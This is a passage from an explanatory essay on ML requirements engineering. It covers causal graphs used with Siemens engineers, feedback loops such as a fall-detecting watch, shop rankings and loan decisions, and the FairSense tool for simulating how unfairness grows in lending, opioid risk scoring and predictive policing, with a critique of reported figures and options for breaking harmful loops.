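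They tried this with engineers from Siemens on a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The air temperature around a motor affects both its cooling and the reading of the sensor on its surface, so a model given only the surface temperature could wrongly report a fault on a hot day. The graph therefore led to a requirement for a second temperature sensor. It also showed that a broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate but does not always stop the cooling, so the training data must include vibrations without cooling faults.

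A graph can also make monitoring more exact. In this one, vibration and air temperature are unrelated. Software could track their correlation while the motor runs and raise an alarm if it became too strong, since one of the engineers' assumptions would then probably be wrong.

In a larger case study, *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such requirements improve a model. They worked with Siemens on a detector for electric arcs, which are discharges across a gap in a circuit that can start fires. The existing training data came from a circuit with a fixed load, but the engineers' graph showed that the load affects both the arc and the current the model uses to detect it. The researchers therefore collected new data with varying loads and also gave the model the frequency spectrum of the current. They trained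 each model ten times and tested it on a type of load absent from both training sets. Average accuracy rose from 82 to 89 per cent.

For a fire-safety device, the kind of error matters more than overall accuracy. Heyn and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of arcs the model detects, rose from 79 to 89 per cent, while specificity, the share of normal samples it correctly identifies, fell from 93 to 89. But their figures are inconsistent. The old model's accuracy of 82 per cent is possible only if the class measured by "sensitivity" makes up about three-quarters of the test samples, whereas they report that three-quarters of the samples show normal operation. The old model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, should be 0.87 by their own formula, not the 0.72 they report.

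The most likely explanation is that sensitivity and specificity were swapped. If so, the new model raises far fewer false alarms but misses about 11 per cent of arcs, up from 7, and the claim that the new requirements help the detector catch more arcs is wrong. The gain in accuracy is the same either way.

The experiment also can't show that the graph itself was necessary. Engineers with a plain written list might have thought of varying the load too, but the researchers didn't test this. A graph doesn't solve the problem of the endless list either, because nobody can draw a cause they haven't thought of. Heyn and colleagues name such hidden causes as a limitation, and in their shorter paper they leave open how to tell when a graph contains enough.

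Graphs seem most useful for assumptions about data. A graph for the smartwatch could show that embarrassment affects which button people press, and therefore the labels in the training data. It would help less in finding out whether responders will come, which a phone call to the emergency service could answer.

These graphs also cannot contain cycles, because a variable cannot cause itself. If a system's outputs affect its own later inputs, engineers have to redraw the variables for each time step.

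## Feedback loops between the system and the world

In a feedback loop, a product's outputs influence what people do, and what they do becomes the product's later input or training data.

Kästner treats harmful feedback loops as another result of wrong assumptions. The designers assumed, usually without writing it down, that the system would not affect the world. According to *Building Fair Products* (2024), Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides by Kästner and Sherry Wu, developers build and optimise most models as if the world were static. This breaks Jackson's rule that E must describe the world with the machine running.

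### The watch and the shop

The designers of the fall-detecting watch assume that people always wear it. Suppose it keeps raising false alarms while its owner is gardening, and each one brings an unnecessary visit from a carer. The owner starts leaving the watch indoors. The company then gets less reliable data about gardening, so its next model raises more false alarms while people garden, and more of them take off their watches.

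*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) describes the same pattern in speech recognition. Non-native speakers get worse results and stop using the product, so the company's training data comes only from native speakers. The problem is hard to detect because the people it affects no longer appear in the data. The measured error rate could even fall as they leave.

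The online shop's developers use purchases as evidence of what customers like, but the ranking itself affects what people buy.

Suppose two equally good products start with 6 and 4 sales. The shop puts the one with more sales at the top of the page, where it gets 8 of every 10 new sales. After five rounds of ten sales, the products have 46 and 14. The leader's share has risen from 60 per cent to about 77, and it will keep approaching 80 per cent, the share of new sales that goes to whichever product is on top. If the first ten customers had happened to favour the other product by the same margin, it would have built up the same lead.

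Checking the ranking against later sales would not reveal the mistake, because the first product sells better in every round, as the ranking implies it will.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

Both of these loops are reinforcing, so a change leads to more change in the same direction. In a balancing loop, a change triggers a response that reduces it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Engineers often call reinforcing loops positive and balancing loops negative, whether or not the result is good. Kästner's chapter on fairness uses "negative" to mean harmful, so the loops he calls negative are mostly reinforcing.

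A reinforcing loop doesn't always run out of control, as the 80 per cent limit in the shop shows. Pagan and colleagues find it more useful to ask where a loop settles. In one of their simulations, about 1,000 people use a platform that recommends a single item, and anyone who doesn't get the recommendation leaves. The larger a group's share of the users, the more likely the next newcomer is to belong to it. The group with less interest in the item shrinks from 504 users to 89 and then stays at about that size. In another, the platform at first underestimates one group's interest, but new data on that group's clicks corrects the error.

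The assumption that a system leaves the world unchanged can also fail in several ways at once. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and identified five kinds of loop, all of which can occur when a bank uses a model to decide on loans:

- People from a group that the bank often rejects may stop applying.
- The decision may change how able somebody really is to repay.
- The decision may change what the bank can measure, since a default lowers the borrower's credit score.
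- A high interest rate for a risky customer makes a default more likely.
- The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its decisions determine its training data.

### Simulating a loop before release

*FairSense* (2025), by Yining She, Biswas, Kästner and Eunsuk Kang, presents a tool for studying such loops before a product exists. It cites Jackson's 1995 paper and the later reference model in arguing that developers must consider the environment explicitly.

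A developer describes the loop in five parts:

1. A model makes a prediction, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan.
2. A decision maker acts on the prediction. For example, a bank approves everyone above a threshold.
3. The state of the world records the relevant facts about the population, such as everyone's credit score.
4. A random function determines how a decision changes that state.
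5. Another random function selects the part of the new state that the system receives as its next input, such as the details of the next applicants.

If q is the state of the world, d the decision and S the first random function, each step of the simulation draws a new state:

qₙ ~ S(qₙ₋₁, dₙ₋₁)

In Kästner's terms, the two random functions are assumptions, one about what the outputs do to the world and the other about how the world becomes input.

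The developer also lists possible values for anything undecided or unknown, such as the approval threshold or the number of points that a default takes off a credit score. Each combination of values is a configuration. FairSense runs every configuration many times, because chance affects each run, and stops when the average result is stable. For each run, it calculates how far unfairness rose above its starting level:

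MaxInc = (highest unfairness in the run) − (unfairness at the start)

Finally, it fits a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each setting, and each pair of settings, contributes to this rise. It ranks the settings and pairs by the share of the variance each explains, which is roughly how much of the difference between configurations it accounts for. A developer can save time by simulating only enough configurations to include every pair of values. In the lending case below, this cut the number of configurations from 768 to 33 and the time from 2.3 hours to six minutes, and produced a similar ranking.

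### The three cases

She and colleagues tried the tool on three systems from earlier research.

| Case | Configurations | Measure of unfairness | Change during the simulation | Most influential setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants | Average rise of 3.2%; about 17% of configurations rose by 10% or more | Type of lender (77% of variance) |
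| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Gap between the average scores of men and women | From 0.253% to 2.859% | Type of model (97%) |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Average difference between districts in their relative number of predicted crime hotspots | From 0.739% to 21.522% | How often incidents outside hotspots come to light (69%) |

In the lending case, one type of lender maximises profit and the other equalises opportunity by approving the same share of the people in each group who would repay. The gap in approval rates grew less under the lender that maximised profit. Liu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion mathematically in 2018, using the same credit data.

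The likely reason is that a loan can harm the person who gets it. To equalise opportunity, a lender may have to approve more low-scoring applicants from the group with the lower average score. In the simulation, a default lowers a borrower's score by 16 to 40 points and a repayment raises it by 8 to 20. If a default takes away 40 points and a repayment adds 20, borrowers gain points on average only if more than two-thirds of them repay. If 60 out of 100 repay, the average score falls by 4 points, and these borrowers are less likely to get their next loan. A lender that maximises profit refuses many such loans because it loses money on defaults, and this also protects the applicants' scores.

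This doesn't show that the profit-maximising lender treats the groups more equally overall. MaxInc doesn't account for the initial gap, so a lender whose gap grew from 30 to 31 percentage points would score better than one whose gap grew from 5 to 10. The difference between the lenders was also modest, at about 2.5 percentage points by the regression's estimate. When She and colleagues measured the gap in credit scores instead, they found a conflict between fairness and profit.

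In the opioid case, software scores patients' risk of addiction. Doctors may refuse painkillers to a patient whose score is too high, even if the patient needs them. The patient then visits more doctors, which raises the score again. Researchers simulated this with public hospital records and two types of model, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The gap between men and women grew by 2.6 percentage points on average, and by a little over one point more with XGBoost than with the neural network, so it must have grown with both models.

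In the policing case, a model predicts where crime will happen, and the police send more officers to the 50 locations where it predicts the most crime. Officers discover more incidents where they patrol, and these incidents become new data for the model. Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically in 2018 that such a system can end up sending police only to the neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. In the simulation, which uses invented crimes, the police discover 80 to 100 per cent of incidents in hotspots and 20 to 50 per cent elsewhere. Raising the discovery rate outside hotspots from 20 to 50 per cent reduces the rise in unfairness by an estimated 10 percentage points, roughly half the average rise, according to the regression.

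### Do the results support Kästner's claim?

At first sight, these results count against it. Design choices mattered most in two of the three cases. In lending, the type of lender and the bank's caution together explained about 94 per cent of the variance. An uncertain fact about the world mattered most only in policing. That case used a single type of model and a fixed number of hotspots, and varied only three facts about the environment, so one of those facts had to matter most.

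However, the ranking explains only why some configurations turn out worse than others, so it leaves out anything they all share, including the loop itself. The type of lender matters largely because defaults lower credit scores, which they do in every configuration. A bank that equalised opportunity to help a disadvantaged group would be assuming that more loans leave the group better off. FairSense would trace the resulting harm to a design choice, while Kästner could explain it by the bank's wrong assumption.

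The shares of variance also depend on the ranges that the researchers chose. If they had varied the discovery rate outside hotspots only between 30 and 35 per cent, that rate would have explained far less of the variance. Moreover, Kästner compares wrong assumptions with coding mistakes, which the simulations did not vary.

The results are more useful for deciding which assumptions to check. The number of points a borrower loses for defaulting explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in lending, so within the simulated range a team could stop debating that number and concentrate on how the bank lends.

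### Is the simulated world accurate?

Yining She and colleagues did not check their simulations against real outcomes. They say a full test would require running real systems under every configuration, which would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they point out that their results agree with the analyses by Liu and Ensign. This is weak support, because they based their models of the environment partly on those analyses. For opioid scores, they knew of no earlier work on long-term fairness to compare with.

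A model of the environment is a set of assumptions, and if these are wrong, the ranking may be wrong too. She and her colleagues answer that the model doesn't have to be accurate. If developers don't know how much a default lowers a credit score, they can try several values and see whether the difference matters. They see the difficulty of modelling the environment as a reason to use the tool.

This works well when the uncertainty is about a number. But, like a causal graph, the simulation leaves out any link that nobody has thought of, such as rejected applicants who turn to expensive lenders and fall into debt. She and her colleagues suggest comparing the model with data from the running system and asking experts to help draw causal loop diagrams. Unlike the graphs of Heyn and colleagues, these diagrams can contain cycles. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam uses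 one to represent a fairness problem and marks each loop as reinforcing or balancing.

According to *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, a project page about FairSense, developers can use the tool for any property that changes over time. For the watch, they could simulate how many hours people wear it after each false alarm and how many falls it then misses.

More recent research studies feedback loops involving language models. *Echoes in the Loop* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) examines loops in recommender systems that use these models, a newer version of the shop's problem. *Observations and Remedies* (Wang et al., 2026) tests loops in which a language model's outputs influence its later training data. Across three tasks, one of the measures of bias rose while another fell, so, as in the lending case, whether the loop seems harmful depends partly on the measure. Wang et al. worked in a controlled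 setting because they could not get data on user preferences from products in use.

### Breaking a loop

Kästner gives developers three options once they expect or discover a harmful loop. They can collect data that the system's outputs influence less, correct for the bias in the model or elsewhere in the product, or decide not to build the product. A bank, for instance, could exclude from its training data any applications that its software rejected automatically, unless a person also reviewed the rejection.

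This would stop the next model from copying the old one's rejections, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some people the model would reject, and accept the losses.

The shop can get the missing information more easily by putting each product on top half the time. Each would then get about 5 of every 10 new sales. After five rounds the totals would be about 31 and 29, so the early lead would be small relative to total sales. If one product were better, it would sell more for that reason.

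Ensign and colleagues' remedy for policing follows the same principle by sending some officers to places outside the predicted hotspots. In She and colleagues' FairSense simulations, the police discovered fewer incidents under settings that were fairer to districts. The fairest of the three settings compared was only slightly fairer than the next, but the police discovered substantially fewer incidents under it.

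Kästner expects developers to miss some feedback loops, which is one more reason to track how much people wear the watch. Counting false alarms would not be enough, because the count also falls when people stop wearing the watch.
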